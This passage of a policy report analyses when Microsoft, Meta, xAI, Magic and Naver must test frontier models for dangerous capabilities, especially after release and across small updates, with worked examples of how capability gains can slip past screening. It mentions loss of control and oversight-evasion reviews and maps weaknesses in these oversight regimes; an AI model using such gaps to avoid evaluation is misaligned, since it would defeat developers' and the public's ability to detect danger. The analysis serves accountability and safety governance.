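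The total is about a fifteenth of the 2025 threshold and somewhat below the EU's. Reinforcement learning added more compute. If the largest reinforcement learning job ran on chips of the same speed at the same 20%, it would have needed about two weeks to take the total past 10^25. The actual length of that training is unknown, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't give a training time, so an outsider can't tell whether the model falls within the framework's current scope.

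Under the 2025 wording, a team building the company's flagship reasoning model was arguably optimising for frontier capabilities and, if so, had to screen the model regardless of its compute.

Even then, a full assessment would probably not have followed. Microsoft AI itself says the model "does not lead the field", and none of its eight scores was the highest in the comparison. The model clearly lacked frontier capabilities under the old definition. This is less certain under the 2026 term, which is undefined, because Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the model as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, where they scored 52.8% and 53.4%.

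Microsoft AI's published safety work is substantial, but it tests the model's refusals, while a full assessment measures what the model could do without them. The company held fifteen rounds of internal red teaming, with more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, and used the results to improve the model's training. The success rate of attacks fell by about 22% in the categories it treated as priorities. The internal red teaming excluded tasks in which the model uses tools as an agent.

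The model card refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations, where Microsoft AI describes structured tests of dangerous capabilities as "out of scope for this release". The remark appears in a passage on red teaming by Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside firms, so it may apply only to their work. The model card gives no risk level. Microsoft's account of the model in its transparency report lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns, but includes no screening result.

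None of this shows that Microsoft broke its own rules. The framework promises to publish a model's risk classification, but only the full assessment produces one. If Microsoft screens a model and finds nothing remarkable, the framework doesn't clearly require it to publish the scores. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the screening or was never screened.

In August Microsoft opened the model to a wider group through a public preview, announced in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (updated on 12 August 2026). Wider access doesn't clearly trigger a new test for a model that has never been fully assessed, because the rule on material changes applies only after the first full assessment. Until then, the only scheduled check is the six-monthly screening, which applies only if the model is in scope.

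There is some evidence that Microsoft tests for dangerous capabilities elsewhere. Microsoft reports that, in the year to mid-2026, it assessed its AI technologies with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let government experts test its models and try to get around their safeguards. In this passage, Microsoft doesn't connect the work to a particular model or to any of the framework's risk levels.

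## Meta: comparison with similar models and a list of changes that need a new report

Meta compares a new model with a group of similar models that it picks early in development, and uses the results to decide what to test next. Microsoft instead screens a model against the best models available. Since April 2026, Meta has also listed the changes to a released model that call for a new public report. A model keeps its risk rating after smaller changes, which are not on the list, even if they make it better at something dangerous.

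### The 2025 framework and its critics

Version 1.1 of the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. For each danger, Meta described "threat scenarios", ways someone might cause a catastrophe with a model's help, and the "enabling capabilities" the model would need. Meta tested for these capabilities in "a first checkpoint", an early saved copy of the model. If they were weak, training continued while Meta watched how they developed. Meta "typically" repeated the tests near the end of training.

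The framework had no rule for testing a model again after release. Meta said only that when it revised the framework, it "may choose to reevaluate certain models". This gap mattered more for Meta than for most companies, because Meta intended to keep publishing its models' weights, which other people could then modify. Meta listed better monitoring of released open models among its research tasks.

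The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published a critique, *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), within days of the framework's release. The Center objected that the framework covered only misuse by people, even though experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Meta gave a model its top risk rating only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and the Center also asked whether a model would still qualify if another could do the same. Meta's glossary suggests not, because the scenario had to be one that would not occur without that particular model.

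The Center's remaining objection is that Meta ran in-depth tests only if a model had all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so a model that could help with one difficult step of an attack might never have been tested in depth. The Center did not mention the lack of a rule for released models.

### Which models version 2 covers

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced the document with version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, refers to this version. Meta added a third danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. For most purposes it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to", which addresses part of the Center's complaint. It also softened the consequences of a bad result. Previously, Meta would stop developing a model rated "critical" and would not release one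 rated "high". Meta may now proceed in both cases if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

The framework applies to a "new or substantially modified" model that meets either of two criteria. The first is training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model meets the second, on dangerous abilities, if it is likely to be more capable in any of the three areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or if it is likely to equal a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

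Unlike the Seoul commitments, that last clause doesn't depend on how capable the most advanced models currently are. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models and the one that powers the Meta AI assistant, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Any new Meta model that is likely to match Muse Spark in that area now falls under the framework, even if other developers' models have advanced well beyond Muse Spark.

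The compute test becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that when Muse Spark came out, Meta claimed it could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". If the claim holds at larger scale, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP to train would need less than 10^25.

### Reference classes and further tests

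At the start of a project, Meta records the model's expected abilities, uses, input types and compute, along with its planned release. Meta compares this profile with its own and other companies' models, and picks the comparable ones as the "reference class". During development, it monitors how the new model performs against what it expected from that class, and whether any enabling capabilities are emerging. Meta calls these indicators "triggers for further evaluations".

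If the models in the reference class solve about half of a set of programming problems, and a checkpoint of the new model solves 70% with a third of its training left, Meta's other expectations may also be too low. That gives Meta a reason to test for dangerous abilities sooner or more thoroughly. Similarly, under the framework, Meta would "typically" evaluate whether a model poses cybersecurity risks once it reaches "a standard of coding ability". This makes sense because breaking into software depends on reading and writing code, but Meta doesn't state the standard, and "typically" allows for exceptions. The framework also doesn't specify the "certain levels" of performance at which red teaming for cyber and biological risks begins.

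Comparing a model with a reference class is a good way to catch surprises. Like Microsoft's screening, it can miss a danger that the leading models share, but Meta also tracks enabling capabilities, and that tracking doesn't depend on how other models perform.

Meta is much more specific about what happens once cyber testing starts. Testers begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, such as a self-contained puzzle or a single vulnerable machine, and give the model ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and needs no more realistic tests. If it scores 75% or more in any category, it moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines. Until it has finished them, Meta treats it as high risk and won't deploy it in that setting.

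The bar is low, as it should be for a screening assessment. If attempts were independent and all challenges equally hard, a model that succeeds on 13% of single attempts would solve 75% of the challenges within ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). The first stage for loss of control is comparable and includes testing whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

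Neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes a score that forces deeper testing. Meta does publish a number, but it determines only what follows from a test, not when Meta must run one. Most of what the framework says about testing applies to development, which Meta defines as ending at release.

### When Meta owes a new report

For models already on the market, the rules on reporting matter more. Meta calls its public risk assessments preparedness reports. It promises one for each "closed or open" frontier release, where "closed" means wide use without published weights. The promise includes four circumstances, "as appropriate":

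| Circumstance | What sets it off | What Meta judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Meta trains a model from scratch | Whether the model falls under the framework |
| Larger update | Compute rises substantially over the last version with a report, or the model crosses a risk threshold | How much is "substantial" |
| More capable update | Significant changes materially raise ability in a dangerous area, for example through new tools, scaffolding, or inputs such as images and speech | What is "significant" and what is "material" |
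| Any other time | Meta deems a report appropriate | Everything |

The third circumstance is the most useful because, unlike Amazon's rule, it explicitly names scaffolding, code execution and agent tools. Meta gives no figure for compute, though some rivals once specified an exact multiple.

The words "as appropriate" could mean that Meta decides whether to report even when one of the circumstances plainly applies, or only that it will report under whichever circumstance fits. Elsewhere Meta writes that a report is "required" only when these criteria are met, which favours the second reading but doesn't settle the question.

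These reporting rules in effect also require testing. A preparedness report must contain evaluation results, the safeguards Meta chose and its reasons for deploying, so Meta can't honestly publish one without testing something. But the duty to report doesn't settle how much Meta must test.

Meta sometimes gives a model to a small percentage of its users before a wide release, for instance in an A/B test. It calls this a controlled deployment. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than anything Meta has deployed, Meta will first carry out a preliminary assessment, and will add safeguards if it finds that the risk is materially higher. This check doesn't cover what Meta calls limited deployments, in which vetted outsiders receive a final version. Meta's general promise to assess the remaining risk before deployment presumably applies to limited deployments,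 but they don't require a public report.

Meta also says it "will" update an existing report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier assessment. Its examples are a major incident and a move from a closed deployment to an open release. The wording is firm and covers events outside the company. But Meta needs evidence to notice that an assessment no longer holds, and it has no schedule for retesting released models to provide that evidence.

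Version 2 is clearer about who decides than the frameworks of Amazon and Microsoft. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and the director is responsible for the reports. The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, under whom Meta is accelerating its work on AI (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Wang therefore makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and he has an obvious interest in releasing it.

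### Small changes and the inherited rating

Section 3.3.1 of the framework covers changes that don't meet these criteria. Meta calls them "non-material" modifications and presumes that they "inherit the same risk threshold as the underlying model". It must keep safeguards at least as strong as before but doesn't need a new report. These modifications explicitly include ones that increase capabilities in the dangerous areas through fine-tuning, scaffolding or tools. Scaffolding and tools are also listed as reasons for a new report, so the two cases differ only in the size of the change. Meta doesn't say how large a change must be to count as material.

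Meta could hardly run a product without some rule of this kind. In its first Muse Spark report, Meta warned that the system behind its assistant "may go through frequent updates". Writing a full report on each update would take a lot of work and make the important reports harder to find. The rule is only a presumption, so if Meta had evidence that a small change had made a model more dangerous, it could hardly keep relying on the old rating. But the framework doesn't require Meta to look for such evidence.

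The safeguards condition gives good protection when the inherited rating is high, because the filters and monitoring stay in place. It gives much less when the rating is moderate or lower. Meta considers such models safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards, so "at least equivalent" safeguards may mean none at all.

Meta's cyber test shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a model solves a simple hacking challenge on 10% of single attempts, and assume again that attempts are independent and challenges equally hard.

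| Version | Change | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None | 10% | 65% | Moderate or lower, after testing |
| Update 1 | A code execution tool | 11% | 69% | Moderate or lower, inherited |
| Update 2 | Fine-tuning on more code | 12% | 72% | Moderate or lower, inherited |
| Update 3 | A better agent loop | 13% | 75% | Moderate or lower, inherited |

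A team comparing each version with the one before sees the single-attempt score rise by one percentage point, which is easy to call non-material. After the third update, the model has reached the score at which Meta would have to run harder tests and delay deployment until they were finished, but nobody finds out because no single update triggered a test. These figures are invented, and a real code execution tool might bring a jump large enough to notice. Gains can also build on one another, since a better agent loop makes more use of an existing tool.

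Meta could close much of this gap by comparing every update with the last version it tested. It does this for compute, but it names no baseline for capabilities, so it could compare them with last month's version instead. Regular screening like Microsoft's would also limit how far a model could drift from the tested version.

The inheritance rule is new in version 2, but Meta doesn't mention it in the change log. Meta does note there that it defined when it will publish reports.

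### What limits the drift

Several other rules work against this kind of accumulation, most clearly the rule that compute is counted from the last published report. Suppose the last model with a report took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and Meta then makes three updates that each add 5 × 10^24 FLOP. No update adds more than 12.5% to the total, but Meta would compare 5.5 × 10^25 with 4 × 10^25, a rise of 37.5%, and have to decide whether that is substantial. This rule helps with long series of training runs but not with changes to tools and scaffolding.

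The 75% line also helps because it is fixed. Crossing a risk threshold is a reason for a report however small the last update was, so Update 3 in the example should get one, provided someone runs the test. Meta also sets separate cyber thresholds for each way of deploying a model, so a model that moves from a chat window to an interface for outside developers needs a new cyber assessment even if its weights stay the same.

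Meta promises to assess "regularly" the catastrophic risk from its staff's use of frontier models, and to send the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It will report faster if it sees an "unprecedentedly rapid" rise in dangerous capabilities, which excludes gradual increases. Every new launch also goes through a mandatory risk review, which could catch a risky update, but the framework doesn't require reviewers to repeat any dangerous-capability test.

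A model is therefore most exposed if Meta rated it moderate and has since improved it mainly with better tools.

### Reports on the Muse models

Meta's reports since April show how it applies these rules. It released Muse Spark on 8 April, a day after the date of version 2, and announced both the framework and a report on the model the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The report is dated 28 April. Unless Meta had published an earlier edition, people used the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could read the evidence for its safety, a delay that the wording "in a timely manner" evidently allows.

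Meta evaluated checkpoints and candidate versions at regular intervals during development, a more regular schedule than its framework requires. Before it let a small percentage of users try early checkpoints, it made preliminary assessments and switched on chemical and biological safeguards. It rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower. Meta postponed its full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop novel biological weapons until "triggered by future deployments", without saying which deployments would trigger it. It also promised additional reports if it released the model in substantially different contexts or in versions with a different risk profile.

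Two such reports followed. In June Meta added a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and covered it in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). The mode is pure scaffolding, so Meta did treat scaffolding as a reason to report. It ran only a "targeted subset" of the earlier tests. The score on troubleshooting virology experiments rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and on practical knowledge of human pathogens from 55.7% to 60.9%. Meta kept the old ratings, noting that the changes were within the range it expected of existing frontier models. Comparison with a reference class can therefore make a gain after release look less alarming if competitors' models already have the same capability.

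Meta did not rerun its tests of hacking ability. It assumed the new mode to be "on par" with Muse Spark, partly because users would have only a chat window, without the tools an attack needs. That reason is sound for this release. Meta also argued that the new set-up would add nothing meaningful to the model's offensive abilities for a given number of tokens. This argument is weaker, because the mode works by using substantially more computation on each answer, so a comparison at equal token counts leaves out most of the change that Meta was meant to assess.

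In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. This time Meta tested hacking ability in full and published the report on the day of release. On Cybench, a set of forty capture-the-flag challenges, the model solved 92.9% at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. On CyberGym, another hacking test, its score rose from 43.5% to 59%. It still failed the hardest simulations almost every time. Meta concluded that it could not rule out high cyber risk without safeguards, and added safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

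If Meta had treated version 1.1 as a non-material modification, the model would have inherited a moderate cyber risk rating that was out of date after only three months. The jump was too large to count as non-material, so the rules worked, but this was an easy case.

Muse Spark averages 46.2 on a set of computational biology tasks in the April report but 39.2 in the July report, where Meta used it as the baseline for version 1.1. Meta may have changed the tasks or the scoring. The gain for version 1.1 is 9 points measured against the April score and 16 against the July score. Adding up small gains over several versions would require each model's score to stay the same from one report to the next.

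Meta has also returned to publishing weights, with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. A copy of its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, has a preparedness section that covers all three dangers and gives risk ratings. Meta's framework is stricter than Amazon's for open releases, because Meta commits to training a model further in the dangerous areas to estimate how capable others could make it.

Muse Spark 1.3 is the harder test of the inheritance rule. Meta released it on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and advertises its "enhanced coding capabilities" on its developer site. Coding is the framework's example of an ability that should lead to cyber testing. It is unclear whether Meta has published a preparedness report on this version or on any other Muse Spark release after 1.1. If Meta judged the changes non-material,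 version 1.3 keeps the July ratings and the cyber safeguards that Meta introduced then. Those safeguards make inheritance much less risky than it would have been in June, but without a new assessment Meta can't know whether better coding has moved the model from high towards critical.

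## xAI: a yearly full assessment with optional checks in between

xAI has something Meta lacks, a deadline for assessing its models again whether or not anyone has noticed a change. The company, which Elon Musk founded and which develops the Grok models, has called itself SpaceXAI since July 2026. It changed its name in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its framework still uses the old name.

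xAI (2026) set the deadline in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that took effect on 30 June. The company "will" carry out a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In between, it "may" run "smaller-scale model evaluations" at "appropriate trigger points". Amazon, Microsoft and Meta don't promise a full assessment at any fixed interval, and Microsoft had dropped its six-monthly one only four months earlier.

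The full assessment covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI identifies scenarios in which a model could cause serious harm, gathers outside evidence such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests "may include" anything from question sets to human uplift studies, so xAI could arguably base a full assessment on benchmarks alone.

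The smaller evaluations help xAI decide whether a model needs more safeguards or its evaluation report needs an update. Unlike Microsoft's screening, they cannot trigger a mandatory full assessment.

### The four trigger points

xAI gives four examples of trigger points, which resemble passages in the EU's Code of Practice:

1. It releases an updated model.
2. A serious incident occurs.
3. The model's use, or its integration into xAI's systems, materially increases risk.
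4. xAI has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed.

Outsiders can most easily see when xAI releases an updated model, because it announces new versions. It is harder for them to tell whether a version counts as an update or a new model, and the distinction matters a good deal.

xAI doesn't define a serious incident. Elsewhere in the framework it promises to investigate the causes and effects of critical incidents, and it "may" perform a post-mortem. An investigation isn't a new evaluation. If a user got weapons instructions out of Grok with a new jailbreak, xAI would have to find out what happened, but it wouldn't have to test which other restricted subjects the same jailbreak opens up.

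The wording on use and integration could cover scaffolding, though "into xAI's systems" may exclude agent software that a customer builds. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes an integration that the wording covers on any reading. Engineers asked an early version of the model to speed up the software that serves its answers. In five hours it worked through 297 possible changes and submitted seven, three of which now run in production. The company reports this as a capability result, without an evaluation of the risks. Three code changes may well pose little risk, but xAI alone decides when such work becomes material.

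A change in the basis for accepting risk is the broadest of the four. It would include a new jailbreak, a better public scaffold or a discovery that testers had underestimated the model. xAI could notice such changes through its planned monitoring of released models, which may draw on user feedback, public forums, code repositories and known malware. But even if xAI concluded from this monitoring that its reasons for accepting a risk no longer held, the wording would allow a new evaluation but not require one.

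The practical difference between "will" and "may" is that xAI could run no smaller evaluations all year without breaking its promise about trigger points. xAI was always free to test its models, so a sentence that allows it to do so adds nothing to its duties. The list is also optional, since trigger points "may include" these four. It does tell outsiders which events xAI considers relevant, which Amazon's framework barely does.

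Some flexibility makes sense for a company that releases models often. But xAI could have promised that it "will" evaluate every update in proportion to the change, which would have let it vary the size of the test but not skip it.

### Evaluation as a precondition for release

In a later, much firmer passage of the framework, xAI writes that its evaluations come before wider deployment and are "a precondition for release of our models for public use". The company "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This seems to make testing compulsory when xAI releases an updated Grok, although the list of trigger points makes it optional.

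On a strict reading, every version that reaches the public is a release of a model, so xAI must evaluate each one first. The passage has no exception for updates. xAI also treats new versions as separate products in at least one legal filing, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which gives Grok 4.6 its own date of entry to the EU market. On this reading, the optional evaluations would be additional checks, such as a second evaluation after launch.

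On a lenient reading, the precondition applies only to a model's first release, and later versions fall under the optional rule that mentions them. xAI could then release an update based on tests of the previous version.

The text better supports the lenient reading on whether updates require new tests. xAI mentions the release of an updated model only in its list of trigger points, where the evaluation is both small and optional. If every update required a full evaluation, there would be little reason to offer a smaller one then. xAI also lists another round of risk identification and analysis among the measures it "may" take before it proceeds. Its promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable has no such qualification, so xAI must still make a decision about each update, but it doesn't have to base that decision on new evidence.

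This makes the line between a new model and an update important, and Grok 4.6 shows how large a change could count as an update. SpaceXAI calls it a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5" in the EU filing and the company's most capable model to date in the model card. On the lenient reading, xAI could have released its most capable model without testing it for dangerous abilities, because it was built from an existing one. The precondition applies to Grok 4.5 on either reading, because that model was the first of a new family.

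### How the timing rule developed

xAI has published five versions of its framework, two of them drafts.

| Version | When xAI tests a model | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025, drafts | Before public deployment, for models not yet in development | "intend to" |
| 20 August 2025 | No general rule; cyber misuse again "in future releases" | "will continue to" |
| 30 December 2025 | Reviews before deployment and before extensive internal rollout | Present tense |
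| 30 June 2026 | Full assessment every year | "will" |
| 30 June 2026 | Smaller evaluations at trigger points | "may" |
| 30 June 2026 | Evaluations before public release | Present tense |

The yearly rule and the trigger points first appeared in June 2026. Earlier versions contained a trigger only for the period before release. In the first draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it intended to evaluate future models on a list of benchmarks before public deployment, and it repeated the sentence in a second draft ten days later (xAI, 2025).

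The drafts covered only models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 4, which began training around September 2024, according to dates that xAI published later. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) points out that xAI published no system card, the usual report on a model's safety tests, when it released the model in July 2025. Among the models on xAI's list, only Grok 4.1 started training after the drafts, around May 2025. By then a new version of the draft was due, since xAI had promised one within three months, though it took six. The intention to test before release may therefore never have applied to any model.

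In August xAI (2025) extended the framework to its existing models, dropped the sentence about testing before deployment, and promised to reassess the risk of cyber misuse in future releases. To be deployed, a system now had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI had to measure these rates to know whether it was meeting the conditions, so the conditions worked as an unstated trigger for evaluation. Its use of the word "maintaining" suggests that the measurements should continue after launch.

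xAI (2025) restored an explicit review before deployment in the version dated 30 December (its file name gives the 31st). That version also described a review of catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before extensive use inside the company. An annual review appeared too, but it concerned outside standards rather than models. None of these versions gave any general rule for retesting a model that was already on the market.

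In June 2026 xAI added the yearly rule and dropped the two numerical conditions, the only ones that outsiders could have compared with published results. It now refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving a figure for either. The trigger point on use and integration, which is optional, is the closest match to December's review before internal rollout. Zhu found that xAI published no account of any of these revisions.

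### A yearly deadline and a new Grok every six weeks

xAI released at least four numbered versions of Grok between March and August 2026. OpenRouter's *xAI* (2026), an entry on a marketplace for AI models, dates the release of Grok 4.20 to 31 March. A beta may have come out as early as 17 February, the date in *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, an unsigned news page. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists that model in preview from 27 May, and xAI itself may have released it sooner. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as SiliconANGLE reported.

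| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous model | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 31 March | | December 2025 |
| Grok 4.3 | By 27 May | 57 or fewer | December 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 42 or more | June 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 | June 2026 |

xAI released three models in the 134 days after Grok 4.20, ending with Grok 4.6, an average of one every 45 days. At that rate it would release about eight models a year. The yearly rule took effect on 30 June 2026, and two models came out in the next six weeks. The first full assessment isn't due until the end of June 2027.

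If xAI did a full assessment of Grok 4.5 just before its launch on 8 July 2026, the next would be due by 8 July 2027. If the company kept up its pace and treated every later model as an update, about eight versions could come out in the meantime with only optional evaluations, each further from the model that xAI had fully assessed. Dangerous abilities can also grow quickly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, Grok 4.20 scored 54% and Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% about three months later. If xAI ran the test the same way both times, an assessment of the older model was out of date by then.

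xAI also leaves open whether the deadline applies to each model or to the company. It promises a full assessment "of our frontier models" at least once a year, and a single exercise that covers whatever is on sale that month would fit those words. If each model has its own deadline, the burden depends on when the year starts. A year that runs from an assessment before release would eventually mean about eight full assessments annually, provided xAI kept the models on sale. A year that runs from the release itself would let xAI replace and withdraw a model before its first assessment was due.

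The yearly deadline is still useful because it would catch gains that build up over many small updates, which Meta's rule on inherited ratings can miss. It would work better if xAI also had to repeat the assessment after a set number of releases or a set rise in test scores.

### What xAI published with its 2026 models

xAI has tested more than its optional wording requires, but unevenly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, a week after the release on OpenRouter's list. The company tested the model throughout training and gave outside evaluators an early version. It also assessed dangerous capabilities under the December framework. The model solved 53% of the Cybench hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that it did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed the current frontier, a comparison with the same weakness as Microsoft's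 screening.

The card gives a result for only one of the two numerical conditions in force at the time. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a modified version of MASK, well below the 50% limit. For restricted questions, xAI reported that a filter refuses "almost all" direct requests, but gave no rate to compare with the 5% limit. xAI ran its dangerous-capability tests only on the single-agent version, although users could also choose a mode in which several agents work together. Scaffolding of this kind can make an old result misleading.

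It is unclear what safety results, if any, xAI published for Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the model's launch, so the public could use the model before it could read the results. xAI may still have met the precondition, because it may have finished the tests before the launch, and the framework commits it only to documenting the results, not to publishing them by a given date. The card doesn't mention the framework, even though the new version took effect eight days before the launch.

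In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI calls some general biology tests "review triggers" but doesn't say what score starts a review or what the review involves. It treats the honesty score as a "release indicator" instead of a pass-or-fail result. A month earlier, under the December version, the same kind of score would have been a condition for deployment.

SpaceXAI published a card for Grok 4.6 on the day of release. The company names the framework this time and treats the biology and chemistry tests as threshold evaluations under it. If Grok 4.6 counts as an update, this testing is more than the lenient reading requires. Outside evaluators also tested the model's hacking ability without safeguards. But the tests don't amount to a full assessment, because the card has none for harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four dangers. xAI had run a simple manipulation test on Grok 4.20. On 17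 August the company corrected several results, including those for honesty and for refusing harmful hacking requests.

SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, which can serve both research and weapons. No version of the framework includes a final threshold for such knowledge. The February 2025 drafts gave example figures, such as 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% and 90.0% respectively. The comparison isn't conclusive, because xAI may have meant the examples for a model with its safeguards switched on. But if it now has different thresholds, it hasn't published them, so readers can't check its conclusion.

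In August xAI offered Grok 4.6 mainly to developers and office users, and it planned to add the model later to its consumer apps and to the social network X. A much larger audience would have more chances to find jailbreaks. Under the June framework, this expansion would be a trigger point only if xAI judged that it materially increased the risk, and even then a new evaluation would be optional.

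## Other Seoul signatories: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA and those without a framework

Five more signatories outside the three largest laboratories have published frameworks. Magic is an American start-up that builds AI for writing software. Naver runs a South Korean search engine and trains its own language models. G42 is a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere sells language models to businesses, and NVIDIA designs chips and also releases models. Some of these frameworks set an exact test score that triggers evaluation, while others have no rule on when to evaluate. For Magic, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, the table uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

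| Company | Clause on timing | Type of trigger | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench" | Score on a named benchmark | "will" |
| Magic | "Prior to publicly deploying models that exceed the current frontier of coding performance" | Release | "will" |
| Naver, 2024 | "Every 3 months, or when performance increases by 6x" | Fixed interval and multiple | "Our goal is" for the interval, "will" for the multiple |
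| Naver, 2026 | "Conduct a pre-launch impact assessment, and continue safety evaluations after launch" | Release of a high-risk service | Present tense |
| G42 | "throughout the model lifecycle" | No stated event | "will" |
| Cohere | "final, multi-faceted evaluations and testing" | Release, by implication | Present tense |
| NVIDIA | "early detection of potential risks" | None | None |

### Magic's 50% line

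Magic's rule is the most precise of the five. At the end of a training run, Magic checks the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, many from coding contests. The maintainers keep adding new problems so that models can't rely on answers they saw in training. If the model scores above 50%, Magic promises to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it to the public.

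A score above 50% therefore requires Magic to have tests ready, but not to run one that day. That promise would be weak on its own, but Magic also says that if a model crosses the threshold before adequate tests are ready, it "will halt further model development" until they are. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta make no comparable promise about missing tests.

The rule also leaves Magic little to interpret. Magic's engineering team runs the benchmarks and must tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model passes the threshold. A member of staff reports the latest scores to the board every quarter. Outsiders could run LiveCodeBench on any model that Magic releases and check the score against the 50% threshold, which would not be possible if the threshold were a word like "major" or "material".

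The threshold is imprecise, however, because LiveCodeBench keeps growing and the rule doesn't specify a version or a range of dates, so a score depends on which problems the testers include. The rule can also miss improvements made after training. Suppose a model finishes training at 46%, and Magic then connects it to a tool that runs its code and returns the error messages, which raises its score to 58%. The rule doesn't apply because no new training run has ended, although customers now have a model that is past the threshold.

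A coding score is a sensible early sign of three of the four dangers Magic lists: cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and keep running without human help. It is a poor sign of the fourth, biological weapons.

METR describes Magic and G42 as companies that had not yet trained frontier models and put off intensive testing until they were close to doing so. On that description, a score of 50% was meant to show that Magic was approaching the frontier. It no longer shows this, because the leading models had passed 50% by early 2025, and by June 2026 they scored above 70% on most of the tests in Microsoft AI's comparison.

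The threshold still works as an early warning because, unlike Microsoft's screening, it doesn't depend on how rival models perform. A developer well behind the leaders would now exceed it, so the main drawback of keeping it is some unnecessary work. Raising it as the frontier advances would be worse, because more capable models would then fall below it.

Magic's release rule, unlike its 50% threshold, moves with the frontier. Magic promises to run dangerous-capability tests before it publicly deploys a model that exceeds the best coding performance available. If the best model scores 90% on LiveCodeBench and Magic's new one scores 75%, Magic must already have a full set of tests in its policy, but its promise to run them before release doesn't cover the new model. When 50% was close to the frontier, few models could fall between the two thresholds, but now a very capable one could. Magic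 could close this gap by requiring the tests for every model above 50%, which a "full system" of evaluations probably ought to do anyway. It is unclear whether any Magic model has passed 50%.

### Naver's three months and sixfold multiple

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) was the only one of the five companies' frameworks to set a fixed interval for evaluations. It sorted AI systems into hyperscale, frontier and future systems, and frontier systems were due for evaluation every three months or when performance rose sixfold. This rule covered only the risk of losing human control over AI. For misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, Naver decided on safeguards before deployment and monitored the system afterwards, with no set interval.

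Naver described quarterly evaluation as a "goal", but said systems that improved sixfold "will be assessed" early. The sixfold rule mattered only if performance rose that much within a single quarter, a pace of about 1,300-fold a year (6^4 = 1,296). Smaller increases were covered only by the quarterly goal. Steady progress would not have triggered the rule, but a single large training run could. If Naver's last model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the next took 1.3 × 10^25, the rise would be 6.5-fold and Naver would have had to assess the new model before the quarter ended.

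A sixfold rise in performance is also hard to measure, since a model that scores 20% on a test would have to score 120%. Naver suggested training compute as an indicator but did not adjust it for better algorithms, as Anthropic did with its smaller multiple of four. Like Meta in its rule on capabilities, Naver named no baseline.

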